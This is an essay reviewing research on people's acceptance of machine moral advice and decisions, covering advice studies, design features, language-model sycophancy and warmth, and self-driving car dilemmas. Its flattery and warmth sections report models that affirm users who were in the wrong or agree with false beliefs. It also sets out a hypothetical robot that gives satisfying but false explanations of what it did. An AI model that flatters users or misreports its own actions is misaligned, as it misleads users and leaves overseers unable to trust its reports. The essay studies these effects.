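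This might be reasonable, since a reader who can see that a promise matters doesn't need to trust the machine that points it out. Landes and colleagues therefore ran a third study, with 663 people, to find out whether the arguments themselves influenced people. All participants received selfish advice. Some got it with the original reasons, others with a neutral summary of the dilemma and no reasons, and the rest with ridiculous reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

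Ridiculous reasons backfired and made people about 7 points more altruistic, but good reasons were no more persuasive than none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if nothing is obviously wrong. They find this worrying because someone who defers learns nothing about why the promise matters and will need to ask again next time.

Another possible explanation is that the bare recommendation prompted people to reconsider reasons they already knew, so spelling them out added little. The reasons for selling the laptop online were obvious, since $300 is more than $200. A dilemma with less obvious considerations would be a better test. For example, a nurse might not know that missing a particular drug is harmless for one day but not for two.

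People treat human advisers much as they treat machines. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl report in *Justification optional* (2026) that their 1,269 participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. If this is deference, people show it towards advice in general, including advice from machines.

Participants in the third study by Landes and colleagues mostly said that AdviceAI had not affected their answers. They also rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change their minds. Many were no doubt right, since the average change was small. But the group's answers did change, so some people must have been influenced without realising or admitting it. Asking people whether they would follow a machine's moral advice may therefore underestimate how much it influences them.

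*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, describes participants who received advice from a robot and often refused to give it credit even when they agreed with it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who went along with the advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better, and none mentioned following it blindly. They may have reached the same conclusion independently, but the studies of persuasion suggest that some would have decided differently without the robot.

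### When people don't know who is speaking

Source labels affect ratings even when they don't affect persuasion, so several researchers have compared human and machine answers with the source hidden. This resembles the moral Turing test, with ordinary readers as the judges.

In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues published an experiment in which people rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans. Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, reports that people tended to find the AI's answers more virtuous and trustworthy. They could also tell which answers came from the machine, so it would have failed a test of imitation. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, note that the human answers came from philosophy undergraduates and suggest that people may have recognized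 GPT-4's answers because nobody had told it to imitate a human expert's style.

*A moral Turing test* compared human and machine justifications for moral and non-moral choices. Participants identified the source more often than chance, but were right less than 75% of the time. They did not prefer the human justifications overall, and they favoured the machine's in particularly challenging moral scenarios.

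Participants often guessed wrongly whether an AI had written a judgement, so the effect of believing that an AI wrote it could be separated from the effect of an AI actually writing it. They were less likely to agree with a judgement they *believed* was an AI's, whoever had really written it. They also tended to disagree with calculations of costs and benefits, possibly because they expected an AI to argue that way. If so, a person who wrote about the number of lives saved could get less agreement because readers took them for an AI.

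Undergraduates are not a very demanding standard, so other researchers have compared a model's advice with a professional's. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of a representative sample of Americans and that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American, 900 people recruited online rated the advice. They considered the model's advice more moral, trustworthy and correct than the column's.

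GPT-4o's training data might have included some of these columns. Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School avoided this problem by testing GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also gave it one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that readers would not be choosing between two very different styles.

Their pilot study included people with more experience of ethical questions than the usual online participants. It recruited 69 business students and a panel of experts, who were mostly academics but included four pastors and a rabbi. When participants saw both pieces of advice without knowing the source, they found the AI's more useful in 57% of comparisons. The preference was clear only among the ordinary online participants, who preferred the AI's advice 59.6% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time and the business students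 51.3%, and neither figure differed significantly from an even split.

### From 72% to 46%

The main Wharton experiment measured how reluctance changes when people see the advice. Its 642 participants each read five of the dilemmas under one of three conditions:

| What participants saw | Choices in favour of the human |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the sources labelled | 53.2% |
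| Both pieces of advice, without labels | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that the wording of the question may account for part of the drop from 72.6% to 53.2%. People who saw only the dilemma said whether they would rather turn to a human expert or to a chatbot like ChatGPT, while those who saw the advice said which piece was more useful to the reader. Someone could consistently prefer to ask a human and still admit that the machine had written the more useful reply. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that people lose most of their aversion once they see how good the advice is, although Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, quotes Meincke giving that explanation.

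The comparison between labelled and unlabelled advice doesn't have this problem, because participants answered the same question about the same texts. Labels increased the share of choices in favour of the human by about 7 percentage points. This is a bias against AI, but far smaller than the reluctance people express before reading anything. *Me vs. the machine?*, which studied advice in general, also found that people rated a text by ChatGPT as less effective and less authentic when they knew its source than when they thought another person had written it.

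In four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice. These were less emotional questions, such as whether someone may move unattended belongings on a beach. Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4's answer was more abstract. A resident who asks the robot whether she can take her pill after breakfast probably also wants a clear answer rather than a list of considerations.

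### Good advice and well-liked advice

All these comparisons measure how good the advice *seems*, not whether it is correct. Even a rating for "correctness" only records a reader's opinion. Usefulness, trustworthiness and thoughtfulness are also partly matters of style. Meincke and colleagues say they could not separate the substance of GPT-4's advice from how smoothly and persuasively it writes.

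According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its broad training, which had led it to a "cultural average". Advice near the average of what a culture already believes will strike most of its members as sensible, even in a society that accepts slavery. The good ratings from academics and clergy are somewhat better evidence, since these raters may notice flaws that others miss, but the panel was small and its members shared much the same culture.

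In the laptop experiments, the same model wrote the case for keeping the promise and the case for breaking it. Each argument shifted participants' answers toward its own recommendation, although at most one of the two recommendations can be right. Participants rated the altruistic advice much higher, by 78.9 to 39.2 out of 100, but the advice they rated lower still changed their answers.

### What people want machines to do

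Whether people will let a machine act depends heavily on the job. The people who would not let HealthComp decide about surgery might be happy for it to check whether the surgeon had obtained consent. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) compared making moral decisions with making sure that others comply with moral standards. In one of its studies, with 302 participants, the average preference score for AI was 46.9 for checking compliance and 34.5 for making moral decisions.

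The participants' reasons also differed. Of those who considered compliance, 35% mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered moral decisions. A human inspector may be tempted to overlook a violation by a friend or an employer, and people apparently expect a machine to resist this. Those who considered moral decisions thought more about the need for a human touch, so a machine's lack of feeling can be an advantage in checking compliance but a drawback in making moral decisions.

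The effect was modest. The typical spread of answers within each group was about three times the difference between the groups. Many people would reject an AI in both roles, and many others would welcome it in both.

Some participants in the military field study similarly distinguished between facts and morals. One considered the robot "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust it for advice. This distinction can be hard to maintain in practice, because a robot that reports only the dangers of cancelling a strike influences the moral decision without recommending anything.

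People might most readily accept the medicine robot if it only checked that the nurses had recorded and reported every refusal. They would be more resistant to letting it decide whether a refusal is serious enough to override the resident's wish for privacy. Yet a care home that started with the first task could drift into the second. If the robot flags some refusals as urgent and a busy nurse usually agrees, the robot is making many of the decisions while everyone still believes the nurse makes them.

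People seeking advice for themselves can use a machine without anyone's permission. Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026. ChatGPT would have considerable moral influence even if only a small fraction of them asked it about a promise or a quarrel. Landes and colleagues suspected that artificial advisers might attract few users because people dislike the idea of moral advice from a machine.

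Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports on a more recent British poll, released in October 2026 by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. More than half of the adults who had asked an AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. They had chosen to ask, so they were probably less averse to AI than others to begin with, and much personal advice has little to do with morality. But some people who would oppose letting a robot make decisions in a care home may already be asking a chatbot moral questions, such as whether to forgive a sister.

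## Design features meant to make machines acceptable

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive her sister may return to it because the advice was good, or because the chatbot was friendly and took her side. Designers may be able to attract more users by changing how a machine looks, sounds and explains itself, without improving its judgement.

Kušić and Nurkić recommend giving machines human-like abilities so that people will accept them. They think people belittle a skill limited to one area, such as playing chess better than any champion, so a machine's abilities should be useful in many situations. They also want machines to have something like emotions, so that people no longer see them as cold and unlikely to help.

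Kušić and Nurkić mention machines built to make mistakes while dancing or drawing, because flawless performance can seem artificial. They want a machine's reasoning to be visible so that people can find out what went wrong and who was responsible, and because a machine that explains itself seems more like a person. They would also use the five moral foundations to match its values to the local culture, so that it meets the expectations of the people around it.

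These claims are plausible, but Kušić and Nurkić support them mainly with theories about how people judge one another. Comparing machines with and without a feature is a better test, and researchers have done this for emotion and appearance.

### Emotion

Terada and Takeuchi (2017), in *Emotional Expression in Simple Line Drawings of a Robot's Face*, had 26 students play the ultimatum game with a small humanoid robot whose head was a screen showing a simple line-drawn face. Each student used a slider to decide how many of 100 points, worth 1,000 yen, to offer the robot. For half the students, the corners of the robot's mouth rose as the offer increased and fell as it decreased. For the others, the face never changed.

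Students who saw the moving mouth offered 51.62 points on average, and the others offered 38.69. In a second study, 40 students believed they were playing with someone they knew in another room, and the corresponding averages were 51.05 and 40.21. The moving mouth therefore had about the same effect whether students thought they were dealing with a robot or someone they knew.

Terada and Takeuchi interpret the higher offers as altruism, but they also mention other explanations. A responder in the ultimatum game can reject an offer, so a drooping mouth may have worked as a threat. The mouth was also straight at an offer of 50, and some students may have moved the slider until the face looked neutral.

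In *Comparing Mind Perception in Strategic Exchanges*, Lee, Lucas and Gratch told 202 people online that a machine could or could not feel emotions, and that it could or could not reason well. Each person then divided 20 lottery tickets with the machine, first in a dictator game and then in an ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, people offered an average of 10.32 tickets to a machine described as able to feel and 8.35 to one described as unable to feel.

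The dictator game gave a less consistent result. When the machine supposedly couldn't reason, people gave it 7.9 tickets if it had feelings and 3.96 if it didn't. When it could reason, people gave it no more tickets for having feelings. People may have seen the machine that could feel but not reason as especially helpless, although Lee and colleagues did not test this.

Participants also rated a machine with feelings as better at thinking. If this happened with the medicine robot, a sympathetic voice could make residents more confident in its judgement about doses, even though that judgement would be no better.

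Lee and colleagues then had 226 people bargain with a virtual robot for up to six minutes over clocks, records, paintings and lamps. Every version of the robot used the same tactics, beginning with an offer worth 40 points to itself and 16 to the participant. After excluding 78 people who had not taken part properly, the researchers found that the robot's supposed feelings made no significant difference to either side's points. But participants sent more happy and surprised emojis to a robot that supposedly had feelings, and more often told it that both sides should be happy with the agreement.

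Bigman and Gray tested whether people would let an emotional machine make a decision, which is more demanding than testing whether they would give it tickets. Their 240 participants listened to HealthComp, the computer system that decides about a child's risky surgery. HealthComp said either that it had no emotions, in a flat voice, or that it had them, in an expressive voice. The emotional version scored 2.43 for permissibility and the unemotional one 2.29, a difference that was not statistically significant.

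One reason may be that few people found the expressive voice convincing. It raised HealthComp's perceived capacity to feel from 1.14 to 1.95, but the human doctor in one of the earlier studies had scored 4.03. Bigman and Gray's analysis also suggests that the voice made HealthComp seem more able to think and feel, which went with higher permissibility, but that something else about the voice lowered permissibility by about as much. They suspect the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at something that seems almost human. They describe the study as relatively inconclusive.

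People seem to want human decision-makers to be capable of feeling. In a related study with 485 participants, Bigman and Gray described a colonel deciding on a drone strike as having either a high or a low capacity for feeling. The colonel scored 3.24 when described as high in this capacity and 2.76 when described as low. A machine might benefit in the same way if people believed it had feelings, but an expressive voice was not enough to convince them.

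### Human-like appearance

A human-like body or face is another way to make a machine seem less alien. Malle and Scheutz tested this with drawings of a repair robot facing a trolley problem about a runaway train in a coal mine. Participants all read the same description of the robot, but some saw a drawing of a mechanical robot and others saw a humanoid one.

In the first experiment, with 633 participants, people who read a neutrally worded version blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for doing nothing than for acting. They blamed the humanoid robot 10.3 points more for acting than for doing nothing, and they also blamed a human repairman more for acting. This result is tentative because the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant, and the second experiment, with 941 participants, found no distinct pattern for the mechanical robot. The pattern reappeared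 only weakly in the third experiment.

If the pattern is real, a human shape changes what people blame a robot for. In the first experiment, however, people rated the humanoid and mechanical robots similarly for trustworthiness, reliability, intelligence and how well liked they would be. A company that wanted to avoid blame would still have a reason to make its humanoid robots slower to intervene than its mechanical ones, even though the right decision about the train does not depend on the robot's shape.

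A face that is too human may make people think worse of a robot's decisions. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes 2021 research in which people judged decisions by robots with human-like facial features as less moral than similar decisions by humans or by robots without such features. The paper suggests that this finding differs from Malle and Scheutz's because a face affects people differently from a whole body, or because judging whether a decision is moral differs from assigning blame.

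Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, found that the effect of a robot's appearance also depends on the decision it makes. In one study with realistic full-body images, people condemned utilitarian decisions more when a creepy robot made them than when a human or a pleasant-looking robot did. But creepy robots received higher approval for deontological decisions. So there may be no single appearance that makes all of a robot's decisions more acceptable.

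*Innocence over utilitarianism* describes another experiment, in which participants watched a staged interview with a robot that either looked very human or was humanoid but clearly a machine. The human-looking robot made people see robots as more of a threat, but only when the researchers said that it could outperform humans. If this holds generally, making machines look human will become a worse way to gain acceptance as they become more capable.

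### Mistakes, explanations and local values

A mistake does little harm when a robot is dancing. The medicine robot's designers could let it hesitate over a greeting but not over a dose. Kušić and Nurkić do not measure whether small, deliberate mistakes make people more willing to use a machine. Bigman and Gray cite research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on algorithm aversion, in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them err. Those errors were in the task itself, however, and people may be more forgiving of a clumsy dance step.

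Deliberate mistakes also give people false information about the machine. A nurse who sees the robot fumble a cup may start checking every dose and waste time she could have spent with residents.

Showing a machine's reasoning is easier to defend, but it is doubtful that this makes people more accepting. Landes and colleagues, and Krügel and colleagues, found that people were no more likely to follow moral advice when it came with good reasons. But these experiments tested advice to people, and the findings may not apply to a robot explaining what it has already done. A daughter who asks why the robot told nobody about her mother's refusal may care a great deal about the answer.

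Explanations are more clearly useful for finding faults. Suppose the robot's record shows that, because it was Saturday, it did not report the refusal. A nurse would see that something had gone wrong. But a robot trained to give satisfying explanations might have written that it was respecting the resident's privacy. The daughter might accept this, and the robot would not report the next refusal either.

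Matching a machine's values to the local culture will probably please people, since Armbruster and colleagues found that people trusted an agent more when they agreed with its choice. Designers may not be able to match values by country, though, because Komatsu and colleagues found similar patterns of blame for robots in Japan and the United States. Even a good match might please the wrong people. For example, children who expect their elderly mother to obey them might welcome a robot that ignores her refusals.

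### A smaller role or a better record

In one study, Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery. Of these, 64 chose the doctor after a recommendation from HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone, and only 4 chose HealthComp.

Giving the machine an advisory role does not change its judgement, and how much the machine affects the final decisions depends on the doctor. If HealthComp's decisions turned out well 95% of the time and the doctor's 75%, a doctor who ignored every recommendation would succeed only 75% of the time, while one who followed them all would succeed 95% of the time.

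Bigman and Gray used these same success rates to test whether people accept a more skilled machine. They asked 201 participants to choose between HealthComp and the doctor. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% picked HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% picked HealthComp and 28% preferred the doctor.

The effect disappeared when participants judged only one decider. In this version, 482 people read about either HealthComp or the doctor, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. They also learned that doctors on average succeed 75% of the time. The higher rate did not significantly change permissibility ratings. HealthComp with a 95% success rate scored 2.63, still slightly below the 2.94 for a doctor with a 75% rate, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

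People may find it hard to judge how good 95% is until they have to give up the better option. A care home could therefore show residents the robot's record next to the human staff's, instead of giving the robot a friendlier face. The record would have to cover more than health, since a robot could achieve excellent health outcomes and still override residents' refusals.

Skill is unusual among these features because improving it also improves the machine's conduct. Acceptance rose with the robot's drawn face, but the robot's decisions stayed the same. Language models can pose a greater problem because the same training shapes both their manner and their judgement, so training one to please people may also change its answers.

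### Flattery

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 leading models with humans and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

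In a 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report testing the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models told the posters that they were not at fault.

Two of the experiments measured how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict in which the forum's members had decided the author was in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either supported the author or agreed with the forum, and answered as if they were the author. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had adapted either to be sycophantic or to avoid sycophancy.

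After the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. In the experiment with written conflicts, the differences were 62% and 28%. Yet in both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

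The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or discuss their point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be why its users were less willing to make amends. For example, if a woman asks about forgiving her sister, the chatbot might focus on her hurt feelings and barely mention her sister's.

In the live conversations, nobody could check who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. The experiment also measured people's intentions and did not track whether they later apologised. But the forum posts show that models often support people whom others agree were wrong, and the experiments show that people like this kind of support. Developers who train a model on users' ratings may therefore unintentionally make it more sycophantic.

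The effects occurred whether the response sounded human or machine-like, so an impersonal tone does not protect against them. Even a medicine robot with no face could flatter a resident by telling her that skipping the heart drug was a sensible choice.

### Warmth

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether a warmer manner is harmless if the developer leaves the content of the answers alone. They rewrote the models' replies in 1,617 real conversations between people and language models, making the style warmer but keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

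The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions with known answers. Warmth raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points across all the tasks, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The gap widened to 11 points when users stated a false belief, for example that the capital of France was London. It was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, compared with 6.8 points for questions without any personal context.

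Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the extra training had simply damaged the models. They trained two of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also scored nearly as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests might think only the tone had changed.

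These were factual mistakes, but good conduct often depends on getting the facts right. Suppose a sad resident tells the medicine robot that she has already taken her heart drug, but the dispenser shows that she hasn't. A robot that behaved like the warm models would be more likely to agree with her. She would then miss the dose, though she might still think the robot was very kind.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether people liked the warm models better, so their experiments tested the models' conduct, not their acceptance. The models are also old, and newer training methods may avoid the problem. When the researchers instructed two of the models to be warm instead of training them to be, the increase in errors was smaller and less consistent. Still, many companies expect people to want warmth. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic,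 as well as companion apps such as Replika, increasingly design their chatbots to be warm and friendly.

### Feelings a machine may lack

A display of feeling might be wrong because it deceives people, even if it doesn't change the machine's decisions. When the medicine robot looks sad about a missed dose, a resident may believe that it cares about her. She may then take the pill to spare its feelings. If it has none, she has acted on a false belief that its designers encouraged.

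One reply is that people know they are dealing with a machine. After Terada and Takeuchi's game with the robot, 10 of the 13 students who had seen its mouth move said they had realised that a computer program controlled it. They could have pitied the robot as readers pity Anna Karenina, while knowing she is fictional. However, the researchers asked only after the game, and some students may not have thought about what controlled the robot before then. The researchers had also delayed the mouth's movements by a second to make the robot seem less like a simple program.

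The comparison with fiction is also weak because people choose to read novels, which require nothing of them, while a resident may not have chosen the robot that prompts her to take a pill. If she is confused, she may not know that it is a machine. And if the face influences even people who know it is only a program, telling them the truth will not remove that influence, and the problem may be better described as manipulation.

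Defenders can also point out that people display feelings they lack. Few would call a tired nurse a liar for smiling at a patient, who correctly takes the smile to mean that she will be kind. On this view, a robot's expression is honest if it corresponds to what the robot will do. A worried face would be acceptable if it meant the robot had registered the missed dose and was about to call the doctor. Terada and Takeuchi's drawn mouth would fail this test if it was meant as a threat to refuse an offer, because they paid every student the same amount whatever the offer.

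This is a good defence of many facial expressions, but a weaker one of *saying* that a machine has feelings, as HealthComp did. That claim is about the machine's inner life, and correctly predicting what the machine will do doesn't make it true. Uncertainty about whether machines can feel is a reason to tell people that the matter is uncertain, but it doesn't entitle a designer to have the machine say it is sad.

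A third defence is that a robot's emotional expressions can benefit the person it serves. A lonely resident may be happier with a robot that seems pleased to see her, and her comfort is real even if the robot isn't actually pleased. This defence is most convincing if she has had a say, for example if the care home explains what the expressions mean and lets her turn them off. The home could not justify the expressions in the same way if their main purpose was to make her accept more reminders.

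Designers can also avoid much of the problem by having a machine recognise feelings without claiming to have any. In the negotiation study by Lee and colleagues, one version of the robot, which could supposedly reason but not feel, kept a neutral face and told participants that they seemed upset. Another, which could supposedly do neither, answered every emoji with "does not compute". Participants rejected fewer offers from the first version than from the second. The medicine robot could likewise notice that a resident is frightened and ask whether she wants to talk to a nurse.

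### Effects on acceptance and conduct

The experiments measured acceptance in different ways, from gifts of lottery tickets to permission for surgery, so effect sizes cannot be compared between rows.

| Feature | Effect on acceptance | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Higher offers in the ultimatum game (Terada and Takeuchi; Lee and colleagues); no significant gain in permission to decide (Bigman and Gray) | None, because the researchers kept the machine's behaviour the same |
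| Human-like appearance | No gain in trust and a possible change in blame (Malle and Scheutz); creepy robots judged more harshly for utilitarian decisions (Laakasuo) | Not measured |
| Deliberate small mistakes | Claimed by Kušić and Nurkić, not measured | Not measured |
| Visible reasoning | Good reasons did not make people follow advice more readily (Landes and colleagues); effect for robots explaining their own actions not measured | Not measured |
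| Values matched to the culture | Claimed by Kušić and Nurkić, not measured | Not measured |
| Advisory role | 64 of 100 people chose a doctor advised by the machine, and 4 chose the machine alone (Bigman and Gray) | Not measured |
| Greater skill | Choice of the machine rose from 7% to 72% in a direct comparison; no significant gain when people judged one decider (Bigman and Gray) | Better by assumption, with 95% success instead of 75% |
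| Flattery | Quality ratings about 9% higher, with more trust and willingness to return (Cheng and colleagues) | Worse: models supported people who were in the wrong, and users became less willing to make amends |
| Warmth | Not measured | Worse: 7.43 percentage points more errors on average (Ibrahim and colleagues) |

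## What people accept and what is right

A flattering chatbot can attract more users while giving them worse advice, so its popularity doesn't settle whether anyone ought to use it. Philosophers of technology therefore distinguish acceptance, which is whether people approve of, permit or use a machine, from acceptability, which is whether they ought to. In an example from Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, the public may accept smartphones that track where their owners go, but it doesn't follow that the tracking is acceptable.

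A survey can establish acceptance but not, by itself, acceptability, because facts about what people do can't alone show what they ought to do. For example, paying the people who live near a hazardous facility can increase their support for it and may make the arrangement fairer, but it doesn't make the facility any less hazardous.

A survey can also leave out people who bear the risk. Taebi, in *Bridging the conceptual acceptance acceptability gap*, warns that policies concerned only with acceptance can overlook ethical aspects of risk, mainly when the risk crosses borders or falls on later generations. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems* examines three projects that turned used water into drinking water, and concludes that even an ideal strategy for public participation is not enough to ensure that a technology is ethically acceptable.

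Acceptance and acceptability can still be evidence for each other. The philosopher John Rawls described ethical thinking as a search for "reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. On this model, an ethicist must consider how people react to a machine, though she may decide they are wrong. If residents hate a medicine robot that comes in without knocking, they have probably noticed a loss of privacy that its designers missed. Their reaction is better evidence if they understand the robot, bear its risks themselves and could refuse it. If they put up with the robot because nobody else would come at night, their acceptance is weak evidence that it is acceptable.

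An ethicist who has good reasons to think a robot is acceptable can also expect well-informed people to accept it eventually. If they don't, either they have misunderstood the robot or the ethicist has missed something. Companies and governments often treat a lack of acceptance as an obstacle to overcome, so they are unlikely to find out which explanation is correct.

### The car people want others to buy

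Suppose a self-driving car can't stop in time and must either hit several pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked about such cases in six online studies. Participants approved of utilitarian cars, which sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, and wanted other people to buy them. But they preferred to ride in cars that always protect their passengers. They also disapproved of regulations that would make utilitarian cars compulsory, and said such regulations would make them less willing to buy a car. In an earlier version of the paper, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) report that participants were most reluctant to buy when they imagined family members in the car.

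Whether people accept utilitarian cars therefore depends on what acceptance means. The participants approved of them as a moral ideal, but were much less keen to buy them or have the law require them.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars* reports that the researchers consider this a typical social dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to free-ride. A buyer is safest if everyone else's car would sacrifice its passengers to spare a group of pedestrians but the buyer's own would not.

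Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring utilitarian cars could lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer vehicles. Suppose 100 people a year die on the roads in a hypothetical region. Self-driving cars that protect their passengers would reduce this to 20, and utilitarian ones to 19. If the law delayed the switch by one year, 80 more people would die in that year. The law would then save one life a year, so it would take 80 years to make up for the delay.

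In this example, public reluctance is a good reason not to pass the law, even if the utilitarian car makes the better decision in a crash. But it does not show that cars ought to put their passengers first. The buyers' preferences also leave out those of pedestrians, who take on some of the risk without buying anything. And the participants were imagining a purchase they could not yet make. Someone who hails a driverless taxi may never think about how it would choose between her and a pedestrian.

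### Whom the car should save

In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published the Moral Machine experiment, which collected judgements about such dilemmas from millions of people around the world. Users saw pairs of unavoidable accidents and chose which one the car should cause. The accidents varied in nine ways, including the number of victims, their age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The researchers estimated how much each feature mattered by comparing how often users spared characters with and without it. For example, if users spared young characters 70% of the time and elderly ones 30%, the preference for the young would be 40 percentage points.

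Users strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and people crossing legally over those crossing illegally. Their choices also favoured people of higher social status. But the experiment gave them no way to say that a car should ignore a feature such as age or status.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should treat different groups. Of those who had to choose which group to save, 87.7% chose women over men. Others could also answer that the car should treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did. Among these respondents, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

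The option may have been popular partly because of its wording. In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues point out that the other two options used the word "kill" and this one did not. The option would have seemed less attractive if it had said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already asked 843 people about a less flattering wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted cars to favour people who were obeying the law. Awad and colleagues calculate that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

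Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from users who had agreed to explain their choices with sliders, on which the midpoint meant equal treatment. The 585,531 users in this analysis still tended to favour the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants had wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Users' slider answers clearly contradicted their earlier choices only on social status, where they now preferred equality. But each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own choices, which may have influenced where the user left it. The researchers found much the same pattern among users who had moved the relevant slider, but these users may still not have moved it far enough to reflect their views.

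So it is hard to establish even what people accept, at least about age. A clear result would not settle what cars should do either. Awad and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that policymakers would propose discriminating by social status, although users did so in their choices. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the experiment made people choose between black and white victims. The choices might reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean that people wanted to share the road with racist cars. Even if they did, such cars would still be wrong. According to Misselhorn, one person might decide in an emergency to save a child instead of an elderly person, but a law that made every car do so would seem to be age discrimination.

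"Treat them equally" is also an incomplete instruction, because the car still has to hit someone. In Bigman and Gray's last study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve, over one that also considered who those people were. When these features don't decide the matter, the car could choose at random, but Misselhorn objects that a lottery doesn't seem to respect the value of human life.

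### What a crash rate leaves out

Dilemmas like these are presumably rare, and a self-driving car can do most of its good by not hitting anyone. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, think such cars could save thousands of lives every year. A crash rate, such as injuries per million miles, measures how well a car avoids causing harm, which is a large part of driving ethically. A company that halved the rate would have achieved something morally important without programming any ethical theory into its cars.

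An overall injury rate doesn't show who is getting hurt. Suppose human drivers injure ten people per million miles, six in cars and four on foot. A driverless service injures only six over the same distance, but one is in a car and five are on foot. Its injury rate is 40% lower, yet it has made the roads more dangerous for pedestrians. Misselhorn warns that designers could shift risk from passengers to other people through technical settings that give passengers priority, without ever saying so. Because companies often keep their algorithms secret, outsiders might discover the shift only by counting injuries separately for each group.

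Other parts of good driving don't appear in the figures. A car might have a perfect record even if it blocked an ambulance, drove past someone another car had injured, or gave a cyclist less room than a considerate driver would, as long as it didn't touch her.

Surveys of public trust measure something different again. A woman who tells a pollster that she doesn't trust driverless cars may not know how often they crash, or she may know but object that nobody will be held responsible if one kills her son. Publicizing the crash rate might reassure her in the first case but not in the second. Low trust in a machine with a good safety record therefore doesn't prove that the public is irrational, though some people may be.

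### Making machines moral to win trust

Some machine ethicists, such as the Andersons, hope the public will trust machines that can reason morally and also have a good safety record. They worry that fearful people might otherwise reject useful machines.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that even if moral machines did put people at ease, this would only make people accept them. They also ask whom or what the public should trust. If it is the algorithm, someone has to open it to scrutiny. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct. If it is the development process, it needs standards and certificates, like those for fair-trade goods. These measures would also be useful for an ordinary lift or toaster, so none of them is a reason to give a machine moral reasoning.

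Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also see an inconsistency between two of the arguments for moral machines. Supporters say unpredictable machines need moral competence, yet they expect the public to trust those machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins admit that people sometimes trust an unpredictable person, but ask how much unpredictability supporters have in mind.

Formosa and Ryan answer that trust has two dimensions. People can trust a car to start in the morning because it is reliable, and they can trust a friend because they understand why she acts as she does. Giving a machine moral reasoning could reduce the first kind of trust while increasing the second. An ordinary bomb explodes unless it malfunctions, whereas an autonomous weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child. The autonomous weapon is harder to predict, but someone who knows its principles can understand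 why it did not explode.

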